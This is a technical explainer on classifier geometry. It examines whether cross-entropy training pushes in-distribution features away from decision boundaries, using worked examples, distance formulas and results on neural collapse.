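# Why cross-entropy training pushes in-distribution features away from class decision boundaries

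## Features, class regions and distance to a decision boundary

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers learn by cross-entropy training, which adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the correct class of each labelled example. The trained network assigns every input to a class on its list, even an input that belongs to none of them. For example, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits will label a picture of a shoe as a digit. Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection look for signs inside the network that could reveal such inputs. An input is in-distribution, or familiar, when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, when it comes from another source, usually one with classes that were absent from training.

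A network maps each input to a point in a feature space, which the last layer divides into class regions. Familiar inputs tend to lie further from the boundaries between these regions than unfamiliar ones. Liu and Qin (2024) used this tendency to build a detector for unfamiliar inputs in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) used it to build a different detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, and attributed the tendency to cross-entropy training, arguing that it pushes familiar inputs away from the boundaries. Whether it does depends on how the last layer turns a point into a prediction.

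### The last layer and its loss

All the layers of a deep classifier except the last serve to turn the input into a list of numbers, the feature vector z, or feature for short. The last layer holds a weight vector w_k for each class k, with as many entries as z, and usually a single extra number b_k, the bias. From these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

The product w_k · z equals the length of w_k times the length of z times the cosine of the angle between them. That cosine is the feature's alignment with the class. Apart from the bias, a class gets a high logit when the feature is long and points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

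To turn logits into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The cross-entropy between a target distribution t and these probabilities is −Σ_k t_k log p_k. In ordinary classification the target is one-hot, with a 1 for the correct class y and a 0 for every other class, so the loss for an example is −log p_y. Bishop, in *Linear Models for Classification*, derives the same expression from the likelihood of the training labels, which is the product, over all examples, of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the −log p_y, so minimising cross-entropy maximises the likelihood of the labels.

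Minimizing cross-entropy maximizes the likelihood of the labels given the inputs. Bishop contrasts this with a generative approach, which models the class-conditional densities, or how inputs are distributed within each class. Cross-entropy has no term for how probable an input is or for inputs from outside the training classes, so any effect it has on unfamiliar inputs is indirect.

The loss also has a form that shows what it depends on. As Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, writes it, in the present notation,

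loss = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(s_y − s_j)))

The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the gaps s_y − s_j between the correct class y and each other class j. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, and widening any one gap lowers it. Training can therefore affect the distance between a feature and a boundary only to the extent that this distance is related to the gaps.

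### Class regions

The decision boundary between classes y and j consists of the features for which the two tie for the highest logit. Setting the two logits equal gives

(w_y − w_j) · z + b_y − b_j = 0

This equation defines a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, perpendicular to w_y − w_j. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces, one where class y has the higher logit and one where class j does. The network predicts y where y has a higher logit than every rival, so the class region of y is the overlap of one half-space per rival, which is a convex polyhedron. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which presents a method for finding the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier, describes the region of a linear classifier in the same way.

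A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. To prove that the region of class y is convex, Bishop takes two features in it and any point on the line between them. Because logits are linear, each logit at that point is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, with the same weights for every class. The logit of y is larger than that of every other class at both ends, so it is also larger at that point, which therefore lies in the region of class y.

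A class region in feature space is convex because it is defined by a list of linear inequalities. Liu and Qin use this definition in their proof, but they mistakenly write that the region is non-convex in general and give this as the reason why the exact distance to it has no simple formula. The mistake is harmless. The exact distance is awkward to compute because the nearest point of a region can lie on an edge or corner where several boundaries meet, and one has to search for it. With three or more classes, the part of feature space outside a given class region is in general not convex. In the space of input images, where the earlier layers bend the boundaries, a class region need not be a polyhedron, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note.

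If the last layer has no biases, every boundary passes through the origin and each class region is a cone, so multiplying a feature by any positive number doesn't change the predicted class. Beggas points out that this holds only without biases. With biases, the regions are still convex, but scaling up a feature can move it across a boundary. If the number of classes is at most the feature dimension plus one and the weight vectors are in general position, there is still a point where all logits are equal, and the regions are cones around that point instead of the origin. Demirel and colleagues use the term "class cones" although the layer in their derivation has biases, so the term is accurate only if the cones are centred on that point.

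### Distance to a boundary

Suppose the network assigns z to class y. To reach the hyperplane between y and j by the shortest route, one moves z straight against the direction w_y − w_j. Each unit of movement shrinks the logit gap by |w_y − w_j|, the length of the difference between the weight vectors, and no other direction shrinks it faster. The distance is therefore

d_j = (s_y − s_j) / |w_y − w_j|

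Doubling every weight vector and bias doubles the logit gaps and moves the softmax probabilities towards certainty. The boundaries and distances don't change, because each distance is a logit gap divided by the norm of the difference between two weight vectors, and that norm doubles too. A network can therefore become more confident about an input without moving its feature.

Liu and Qin show in Theorem 3.2 that, with more than two classes, d_j is a lower bound on the distance to class j. They define that distance as the length of the smallest change to the feature that makes the network predict j. The network predicts j only if the logit of j exceeds all the others, not only that of y, so the region of j lies wholly on the far side of the hyperplane between y and j. The distance to the region is therefore at least d_j, the distance to the hyperplane.

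The bound is exact for the nearest rival. The straight path from z to the closest point on the nearest hyperplane crosses no other hyperplane between y and a rival, because the others are all at least as far away. At that point no third class has a higher logit than y, so the point lies on the edge of the nearest rival's region. The smallest of the d_j is therefore the true distance from the feature to a change of prediction, while the rest may understate the distance to their classes. Liu and Qin found a relative error below 1.5% in practice. On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, an iterative search for the distance took 992 milliseconds per image, while the formula added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds that classification took.

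A feature has a distance to the decision boundary between its predicted class and each rival class. Published work does not always distinguish the smallest of these distances from their average, and the two can rank inputs differently. Liu and Qin's detector uses the average, divided by the feature's distance from the mean of the training features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes this detector as scoring the distance to the nearest boundary, although the formula it gives averages over all rival classes.

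### An example with three classes

For example, a classifier with three classes and no biases could have weight vectors of length 1 that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which is the largest angle that three vectors can all have between them. Each boundary runs halfway between two weight vectors, 60 degrees from either. The difference between any two weight vectors has length √3, about 1.73.

A feature of length 2 that points along the weight vector of class 1 has logits 2, −1 and −1. Softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.909. The logit gap between class 1 and each other class is 3, so the distance to each boundary is 3/√3, or 1.73. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

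| Feature | Probability of class 1 | Nearest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2, along its weight vector | 0.909 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Length 4, along its weight vector | 0.995 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Length 2, turned 40° towards class 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| Length 4, turned 40° towards class 2 | 0.914 | 1.37 | 2.65 |

When a feature is turned by an angle θ towards a rival class, its distance to the nearest decision boundary is its length times sin(60° − θ). A change in length can therefore offset a change in direction, and vice versa. Doubling the length doubles the distance, while turning the feature by 40° at a fixed length reduces the distance by about three fifths.

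The long turned feature in the last row has a slightly higher probability than the feature of length 2 that points straight along its weight vector (0.914 against 0.909) and a larger average distance (2.65 against 1.73). Yet it is closer to its nearest decision boundary, at 1.37 against 1.73. Its average distance is larger only because it lies far from class 3. Neither softmax confidence nor average distance is therefore a reliable measure of the distance to the nearest boundary.

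The turned feature of length 2 also shows why Theorem 3.2 gives only a lower bound on the distance to a distant rival's region. The formula puts the feature 1.97 from the hyperplane between classes 1 and 3, but the closest point on that hyperplane is in the region of class 2. The closest point of class 3's region is the origin, at a distance of exactly 2.

Distances also depend on the scale of a network's features. Demirel and colleagues prove that if one bias-free network's features are k times those of another, the two networks make identical predictions but all the distances differ by a factor of k. Raw distances from different networks are therefore not comparable without normalisation.

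### The claim

Demirel and colleagues give their explanation in an appendix, alongside a small test in which images of handwritten digits, which the model was trained on, lay further from the boundary on average than images of clothing. They write that cross-entropy training maximises the class-conditional log-likelihood, which "drives features to align strongly with their corresponding weight ...". As a result, in-distribution features end up "deep inside their class cones and therefore further from the boundary". Images from outside the training distribution, they argue, "do not match strong class-specific patterns", so their features align less and land closer to the boundary. The likelihood that cross-entropy training maximises is the probability of the label given the image, which Bishop calls conditional on the input. "Class-conditional likelihood" usually means the probability of the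 image given the class, which cross-entropy does not model.

The passage runs together four statements, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Alignment: cross-entropy training turns the features of familiar inputs towards the weight vectors of their classes.
- Depth: familiar inputs consequently lie far from the boundaries of their class regions.
- Contrast: unfamiliar inputs align less and lie closer to a boundary.
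- Cause: cross-entropy is what produces this arrangement.

A feature can align perfectly with its class's weight vector and still lie close to a decision boundary. In the three-class example, a feature of length 0.5 that points exactly along its weight vector lies only 0.43 from the nearest boundary and gets a probability of 0.51. The turned feature of length 2 is less well aligned but further from the boundary. The argument therefore also needs a premise about how long features become. Even if in-distribution features lie far from the boundaries, it doesn't follow that the features of unfamiliar inputs lie closer, because a loss with no term for those inputs leaves open where their features land. A test on a single network trained with cross-entropy also cannot show that another loss would have arranged the features differently.

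Most of the evidence on the contrast comes from detection experiments, in which a detector scores every input and treats high-scoring inputs as familiar. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains, and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports it as "FPR at 95% TPR".

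## What one gradient step does to a feature

Each step of gradient descent moves a network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. To see most simply how this affects a feature's position, we can treat the feature z of one training example as if descent moved it directly, with the last layer fixed. A real network moves its features only by changing parameters that all inputs share, a complication covered at the end of the section.

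### The push on the feature

Write g_k = s_y − s_k for the logit gap between the correct class y and a rival k. Differentiating the loss, log(1 + Σ exp(−g_k)), shows that it falls at rate p_k, the current probability of class k, as g_k grows. The gap itself grows fastest when z moves along w_y − w_k. By the chain rule, the direction of steepest descent is

v = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (w_y − w_k)

and a step of size η replaces z with z + ηv.

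Each vector w_y − w_k points straight away from the boundary between classes y and k, so the step is a sum of pushes away from the boundaries, with the largest weight on the most probable wrong class. In the three-class example, the feature of length 2 that was turned 40 degrees towards class 2 has a probability of 0.23 for class 2 and 0.025 for class 3, so the push away from class 2 is about nine times as strong as the push away from class 3. The step points 25 degrees from w_1, on the side away from class 2, and is within 5 degrees of the perpendicular to the nearest boundary.

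The weights p_k add up to 1 − p_y, so the push fades as the network becomes confident in the correct class. For the feature of length 2 along its class's weight vector, v has length 0.136. At length 4, v is about 18 times shorter, at 0.0074. The push never reaches zero, so features would keep lengthening, ever more slowly, if nothing else in training stopped them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split the same step differently, into a "pull" of (1 − p_y) w_y towards the correct class's weight vector and a "push" of −Σ p_k w_k away from the others. In their example, a feature of class 3 lies close to the weight vector of class 1, so the push away from class 1 dominates and the step deviates from the direction of w_3. They count this deviation as an inaccuracy because their goal is to align the feature with w_3. It is not an inaccuracy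 if the goal is to increase the feature's distance from the nearest boundary, since the quickest way to do that is to move straight away from the boundary.

### The matching pull on the weight vectors

Training also updates the last layer. For the same example, a gradient descent step adds η(1 − p_y) z to the correct class's weight vector w_y and subtracts η p_k z from every other class's weight vector w_k, so w_y moves towards the feature z and the others move away from it. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with a misclassified galaxy, which shifts several weight vectors at once.

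With z fixed, this step widens the logit gap between class y and every other class k by η(1 − p_y + p_k)|z|². In a layer without biases, d_k equals the length of z times the cosine of the angle between z and w_y − w_k. The step adds a positive multiple of z to w_y − w_k, which turns that vector towards z, so none of the distances d_k can decrease.

Over a whole training set, every example of class k pulls w_k toward its feature, and every example of another class pushes w_k away from its feature. Yang and colleagues point out that the pushes dominate for a rare class. Two rare classes get nearly the same pushes, so their weight vectors end up close together or even merge. *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) illustrates the same effect with a diagram of two common and two rare classes. If two weight vectors merged completely and there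 were no biases, the two classes would tie for every feature, and no feature could lie deep inside either class region.

### What a step guarantees

Logits are linear in z, so moving z by ηv changes the gap to rival k by exactly η(w_y − w_k) · v. Multiplying each change by p_k and adding over the rivals gives

Σ_{k≠y} p_k Δg_k = η v · v = η|v|²

The average of the logit gaps, weighted by the rivals' probabilities before the step, therefore rises at every step unless v is zero. If the step is small enough, the loss also falls. The vector v is zero only if w_y is a weighted average of its rivals' weight vectors, and in a layer without biases, such a class never has the highest logit on its own.

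This guarantee does not apply to a single gap. Suppose that w_y = (0, 0.1), rival A has weight vector (1, 0) and rival B has (−1, 0). The rivals' weight vectors point in opposite directions, so moving away from one means moving toward the other. We can add a third rival C, with the same weight vector as B, to represent a class that closely resembles B. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

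| Rivals | Feature before the step | Gap to A | Gap to B (and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.5, 10) | 0.50 → 0.71 | 1.50 → 1.29 |
| A, B and C | (0.2, 10) | 0.80 → 0.73 | 1.20 → 1.28 |
| A, B and C | (0.5, 10) | 0.50 → 0.58 | 1.50 → 1.43 |

Each distance is the gap divided by 1.005, so the two are almost equal. The loss falls in all three cases. With A and B alone, the feature moves away from A and towards B. With C added and the feature at (0.2, 10), A is the most likely rival, but B and C together outweigh it, and the step moves the feature closer to its nearest boundary. At (0.5, 10), A outweighs B and C together, and the distance to the nearest boundary grows while the average distance shrinks.

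These reversals don't last if the last layer stays fixed and some direction widens every gap, as (0, 1) does here. The loss is convex in z, so repeated small steps bring it towards its lowest possible value, zero, which it can approach only if every gap grows without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that every gap also tends to infinity in the mirror-image case, where the inputs to the last layer stay fixed and descent moves the weights.

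### Why alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient

Adding the same vector c to every class weight vector adds c · z to every logit, so no probability changes. The differences w_y − w_k also stay the same, and so do all boundaries and distances to them. But the cosines between features and weight vectors change. In the three-class example, w_1 is (1, 0), and the feature (2, 0) points in the same direction. Adding (−2, 0) to all three weight vectors turns w_1 into (−1, 0), so the feature now points in the opposite direction from w_1. Its class still has a probability of 0.909, and the feature is still 1.73 from the nearest boundary.

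*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) confirms the invariance numerically for a random layer with 10 classes and 32 feature dimensions. Across 100 random changes of this kind and 1,000 features, no probability moved by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Each change also included an invertible linear transformation of the features and a compensating transformation of the weights. Such a transformation can stretch the feature space along one axis and shrink the weights along it by the same factor. This changes lengths, angles and distances but leaves the logits the same. Beggas constructs a family of three-class layers in which the logits form a perfectly symmetric pattern and the features do not. The loss value therefore does not determine a feature's alignment or its distance to a boundary.

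Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes the freedom to shift all the weight vectors together, because the shifted version whose weight vectors sum to zero has the smallest total squared size. For a single example, the moves (1 − p_y) z and −p_k z add to zero over all classes, so the loss gradient never changes the sum of the weight vectors. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) shows that in the limit of small steps this sum stays constant without weight decay and shrinks exponentially with it, at a rate that depends only on the strength of the decay. The paper's formula closely matched the sums measured in the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, during training on the Tiny ImageNet dataset.

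Whether the class weight vectors sum to zero depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that the sum vanishes under stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, but find that it does not under AdamW. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the moves no longer cancel across classes, and it applies weight decay outside this rescaling. In a small network trained on images of clothing, the squared length of the sum, divided by the number of classes, ended at 0.0002 with stochastic gradient descent and at 5.33 with AdamW, far above its starting value. Cosines between features and raw weight vectors are therefore hard to interpret in a network trained with AdamW unless one first subtracts the mean weight vector.

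Even when the weight vectors sum to zero, a feature that points exactly along its own class's weight vector can lie in another class's region. With w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (2, 1) and w_3 = (−3, −1), the feature (1, 0) points exactly along w_1 and has a cosine of only 0.89 with w_2. But because w_2 is longer, the logits are 1, 2 and −3, and the network assigns the feature to class 2. If the correct label is class 1, the next gradient step moves the feature in the direction (−0.71, −0.72), which turns it away from w_1. The region for class 1 lies between 45 and 76 degrees from w_1, on the side away from w_2.

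### The best direction at a given length

If the last layer is fixed and has no biases, the feature direction that gives the lowest loss depends on the feature's length.

For a feature z with a very small norm, all logits are close to zero and the probabilities are close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The other classes then affect the loss about equally. The loss is approximately log K − z · (w_y − m), where m is the mean of all the weight vectors, so moving z in the direction of w_y − m reduces it fastest.

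For a very long feature, the rival with the smallest logit gap accounts for almost all of the loss, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) derive this limit in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*. They use features and weight vectors of length 1 and divide all logits by a temperature that tends to zero, which has the same effect as making the features very long. They measure a class's separation as the distance from its weight vector w_y to the convex hull of its rivals' weight vectors (the smallest convex set that contains them). If w_y lies outside the hull, this distance is the largest value that the smallest gap can take for a feature of length 1, and the best direction runs from the closest point of the hull to w_y.

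These directions can be far apart, as in the layer with w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (2, 1) and w_3 = (−3, −1). The table gives the gaps and distances for a class 1 feature of length 1, and all of them grow in proportion to the feature's length.

| Direction | Gap to class 2 | Gap to class 3 | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along w_1: lowest loss for very short features | −1.00 | 4.00 | outside the class region |
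| 68° from w_1: lowest loss for very long features | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 60° from w_1: furthest from the boundaries | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.27 |

For very short features, the direction with the lowest loss lies in the region of class 2. For very long features, it lies in the correct region, but only half as far from the nearest boundary as a feature of that length could be. Cross-entropy falls as the logit gaps grow, but the distance to a boundary is the gap divided by |w_y − w_k|, which is 4.12 for class 3 and 1.41 for class 2. Equal gaps therefore leave the feature much closer to the boundary with class 3. At a fixed length, the direction with the lowest cross-entropy is not, in general, the one that takes a feature deepest into its class region.

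The conflict disappears when the last layer is a simplex frame, where the weight vectors have equal lengths and are spread equally and as widely as possible. Then m is zero, the closest point of the rivals' hull lies directly opposite w_y, and all the differences w_y − w_k have the same length. The best direction for short features, the best direction for long ones and the deepest direction are therefore all the direction of w_y. Yang and colleagues prove that if the last layer is a fixed simplex frame and features have a maximum length, the loss is lowest when every feature points along its class's weight vector at that maximum length, even when some classes have far more examples than others. Beggas proves that, for logits with their mean subtracted, the loss at any given length of the logit vector is lowest when all rivals have the same logit. This carries over to the directions of features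 only if the last layer preserves angles, as a simplex frame does for features in the space that its vectors span.

### Shared parameters and a two-dimensional simulation

In a real network, gradient descent moves a feature by changing the parameters of the layers that produce it. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the feature with respect to those parameters, a small step on one example moves its feature by approximately η J Jᵀ v instead of ηv. The direction can differ from v, but the dot product v · (J Jᵀ v) is the squared length of Jᵀ v, so it cannot be negative. To a first approximation, the weighted average of the example's gaps still does not fall.

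This holds only for the example that produced the step. The same parameter change moves the feature of any other input by approximately η J′ Jᵀ v, where J′ is the matrix of derivatives for that input, and this movement can be in any direction. A step on one photograph can therefore move another training photograph's feature closer to a boundary. It also moves the features of unfamiliar inputs, although the loss has no term for them. Beggas cites this coupling between examples as a reason not to treat the gradient formula as a description of how features move during training.

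Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, simulated features without this coupling. They drew points in the plane from two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, centred at (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0). A point counted as familiar if its probability density under at least one cluster exceeded a threshold, and as an outlier otherwise. They initialised the last layer to best separate the clusters, then used gradient descent to move the points themselves and plotted them after every step.

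Wu and colleagues state that cross-entropy training on familiar points alone pushes features away from the boundary, and the gradient formula implies the same. With two classes there is only one rival, so the weighted average of the gaps is the single gap between the two classes, and the step moves the feature directly away from the boundary. The reversals in the examples with several rivals cannot occur, so the two-class case is the most favourable one for the claim that cross-entropy pushes features away from boundaries.

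The plots show the effect of adding a loss term for the outliers that is lowest when both classes have a probability of one half, as in Outlier Exposure, a common method for training detectors. The term pulled the outliers towards the boundary between the two classes. Some had started beyond a cluster, further from the boundary than the familiar points, and had to pass through the cluster on the way, so familiar and unfamiliar features mixed. Without the term the outliers would not have moved, because each point in the simulation is a separate variable and cross-entropy on the familiar points has no gradient with respect to the others.

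## Why features and class weight vectors come to point the same way

When the last layer is a simplex frame, the direction of its class's weight vector gives a feature the lowest loss and takes it furthest from the boundaries. The usual account of alignment must therefore explain why a trained last layer would be close to a simplex frame. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last layers of image classifiers approach a simplex frame late in training while the features of each class gather around the matching weight vector, a pattern they named neural collapse.

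### The simplex frame and neural collapse

A simplex frame is a set of K vectors of equal length in which every pair has a cosine of −1/(K−1). K vectors cannot spread any wider. If they have length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus K(K−1) times their average pairwise cosine. A squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K−1). A simplex frame reaches this limit, so its vectors sum to zero. They are 120 degrees apart for three classes, 96.4 degrees for ten and 90.06 degrees for 1,000.

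Papyan and colleagues describe collapse in terms of class means, the average feature of each class. They centre these by subtracting the global mean, the average over all classes. Neural collapse has four parts:

- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The centred class means approach a simplex frame.
- The weight vectors approach the centred class means, up to a common scale factor.
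- The network comes to assign each feature to the class with the nearest mean.

Weight vectors can align exactly with the centred class means without aligning exactly with the raw features. Many networks end with a step that sets negative feature entries to zero, so the global mean cannot be zero. Suppose the features of three classes have collapsed to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The centred means form a perfect simplex frame, and the weight vectors can match them exactly, but the cosine between a raw feature and its class's weight vector is then only 0.82. If the biases cancel the contribution of the global mean, the distances to the boundaries depend only on the centred features.

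### What Papyan, Han and Donoho measured

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Every training set had the same number of images in each class. They used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and tried 10 learning rates for each network on ImageNet and 25 on each other dataset, which gave 480 models. For each pairing of network and dataset, they kept the model with the lowest final test error. Training ran for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, well beyond the point where the networks classified almost every training image correctly.

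They tracked several quantities that are zero under complete collapse.

| Part of collapse | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Features shrink to class means | Spread within classes relative to the spread between class means |
| Simplex frame, equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average |
| Simplex frame, equal angles | Standard deviation of the pairwise cosines, and their average difference from −1/(K−1) |
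| Alignment | Squared distance between the weight vectors and the centred class means, after scaling each set to the same total size |
| Nearest class mean | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

Papyan and colleagues report that all of these quantities decrease during training, and that the spread within classes keeps shrinking long after the training error reaches zero. Their results section plots the decreases as curves but has no table of final values, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. Every quantity except the last is measured on training images, so it remains unclear where new images of the same classes fall in feature space.

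They do report a related distance, the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction, as a fraction of the image's norm. They estimated it with DeepFool on 100 test images per network. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this fraction rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the pairings of network and dataset. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few pairings account for most of the gain. DeepFool measures distance between images, which may not track distance between features.

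With fixed features that a linear layer can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that make every logit gap at least 1. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the features have already collapsed to a simplex frame, the max-margin weight vectors are the centred class means, up to scale. Alignment therefore follows from how the features are arranged, but explaining that arrangement requires a theory in which the features change during training.

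### Why a simplex frame has the lowest loss

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, reduce the problem to one feature z_k and one weight vector w_k for each of K classes, all of length 1, with no biases. The feature dimension is at least K−1, so that a simplex frame fits. They prove that the total loss is lowest when the features form a simplex frame and each feature equals its class's weight vector.

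The proof uses convexity twice. Let G_y be the average of the K−1 logit gaps between class y and its rivals. The loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), and because the exponential function is convex, it is at least

log(1 + (K−1) exp(−G_y))

with equality only if all the gaps are the same. This expression is itself convex in G_y. For a given average of G_y over the classes, the total loss is therefore lowest when every class has the same G_y.

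It remains to make that average as large as possible. Write m for the mean of the weight vectors and c for the mean of the features. The average of G_y over the classes is then

(1/(K−1)) Σ_y (w_y − m) · (z_y − c)

For vectors of length 1, this sum is largest when both means are zero and every z_y equals w_y, which gives an average gap of K/(K−1). Maximizing the sum therefore aligns the features with the class weight vectors. Requiring all gaps to be equal then gives the simplex frame, because if the vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine, that cosine must be −1/(K−1).

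For example, four classes in three dimensions can have weight vectors that point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which is a simplex frame, or to the corners of a square. Suppose each feature equals its class's weight vector. The gaps then average 4/3 in both arrangements. In the tetrahedron they are all equal, and the loss per class is 0.583. In the square they are 1, 1 and 2, and the loss is 0.627, because the two narrow gaps raise the loss more than the wide one lowers it.

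Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replace the fixed lengths with penalties, which is closer to how people train networks. They use the unconstrained-features model, in which every training example has its own feature that descent can move freely. They minimize the cross-entropy loss plus penalties on the squared sizes of the weights, features and biases, assuming equal class sizes and a feature dimension of at least K.

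At a minimum, the push v = Σ p_k (w_y − w_k) from the previous section balances the penalty's pull on each feature towards zero, so the feature is a positive multiple of v. If all rivals have the same probability p, then v = pK(w_y − m), where m is the mean of the K class weight vectors. Weight decay makes m zero, so the feature points along w_y. With the weights fixed, the penalised loss is strictly convex in each feature and is the same function for all examples of a class. These examples therefore share a single best feature, which is why the features of a class collapse to one point.

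Zhu and colleagues prove that at every global minimum, the weight vectors form a simplex frame, all the features of a class are the same multiple of its weight vector, and all the biases are equal. If the feature dimension exceeds K, every other point with zero gradient is a saddle with some direction along which the loss decreases, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not end at one.

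They also trained a real network, ResNet-18, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three optimisers (stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS). All three produced collapse, although Zhao and colleagues' AdamW results show that not every optimiser does. Collapse also appeared when they gave the training images random labels. So aligned training features aren't evidence that a network has learned what distinguishes the classes, and we can't use them to predict where it will place an unseen image.

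### How deep an aligned feature lies

Suppose that the weight vectors form a simplex frame of length 1, without biases, and that a feature of length r points along w_y. Its logit gap to every rival is r(1 + 1/(K−1)), or rK/(K−1). The squared length of w_y − w_k is 2K/(K−1). Dividing the gap by the length gives the distance to every boundary of the class region:

distance = r · √(K / (2(K−1)))

The distance is 0.87r for three classes, 0.75r for ten and about 0.71r for 1,000. Longer weight vectors give the same result.

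A feature z of length r is farthest from the decision boundaries of its class y when it points along w_y. Because the weight vectors sum to zero, adding w_y − w_k over all rival classes k gives K w_y. The average distance from z to the boundaries is therefore proportional to w_y · z, which is largest when z points along w_y. The distance to the nearest boundary cannot exceed the average, and the two are equal when z points along w_y, so this direction maximises both.

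For training examples, this supports the step from alignment to depth in the explanation by Demirel and colleagues if the last layer is a simplex frame. A feature that points in the mean direction of its class is then as far from the boundaries as its length allows. The formula gives a distance proportional to the feature's length r, so it doesn't determine absolute depth unless the length is fixed.

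### Logits do not determine features

Beggas separates what the labels specify, what cross-entropy adds and what depends on the sizes of the features and weights.

The labels treat all the wrong classes alike, so the one pattern of logits that matches this symmetry for an example of class 1 gives the wrong classes equal logits. At any fixed length of the mean-subtracted logit vector, cross-entropy is lowest for this pattern. But training does not hold that length fixed, and other patterns can also drive the loss to zero. With three classes, let the logits be t times (2, 0, −2) for class 1, (−2, 2, 0) for class 2 and (−2, 0, 2) for class 3. The loss approaches zero as t grows, but the cosines between these vectors stay at −1/2, −1 and 1/2, whereas those of a simplex frame are all equal.

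Even a symmetric pattern of logits does not determine the features, because stretching the features and shrinking the weights to match leaves every logit the same. The table shows the effect on one of Beggas's three-class layers, in which each feature starts out equal to its weight vector. The stretched version doubles every feature along one axis and halves it along the other. In both versions, every logit gap is 1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.58.

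| Version | Alignment of a class 1 feature | Distance to nearest boundary, any class | Total squared size of features and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features equal weights | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4.0 |
| Stretched | 0.52 | 0.40 | 8.5 |

The two versions have the same loss and differ only in size. Beggas proves that, among all features and weights that produce the symmetric logits, the total squared size is smallest exactly when each class's feature equals its weight vector. At this minimum, they form a simplex frame. The features and weights must match because the total equals a constant plus the squared difference between them. A penalty on the weights alone would not be enough, since a network could shrink the weights and lengthen the features without changing any logit.

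Cross-entropy therefore aligns features with class weight vectors only when something limits the size of both. Lu and Steinerberger fix the lengths of both, while Zhu and colleagues penalise their size directly. Real training usually penalises the parameters of the earlier layers instead of the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits the features indirectly, because bounded inputs and small parameters can produce only short features.

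### From free features to full networks

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves a version of the result without assuming free features. It covers ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Both use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature so that its entries average to zero and its length is the square root of the feature dimension.

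As the number of blocks grows, the features and last-layer weights that minimize the whole network's loss plus weight decay get arbitrarily close to the optimum of an unconstrained-features model in which all features have the same fixed length. For cross-entropy with equal class sizes, that optimum is complete collapse. This result holds for constant weight decay if each block has one linear layer in its feed-forward part. With two, as in standard transformers, it requires weight decay that shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper.

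Layer normalisation also fixes the feature length in the depth formula. For 512-dimensional features this length is 22.6, so with ten classes a fully collapsed feature lies 16.9 from the boundary with each other class.

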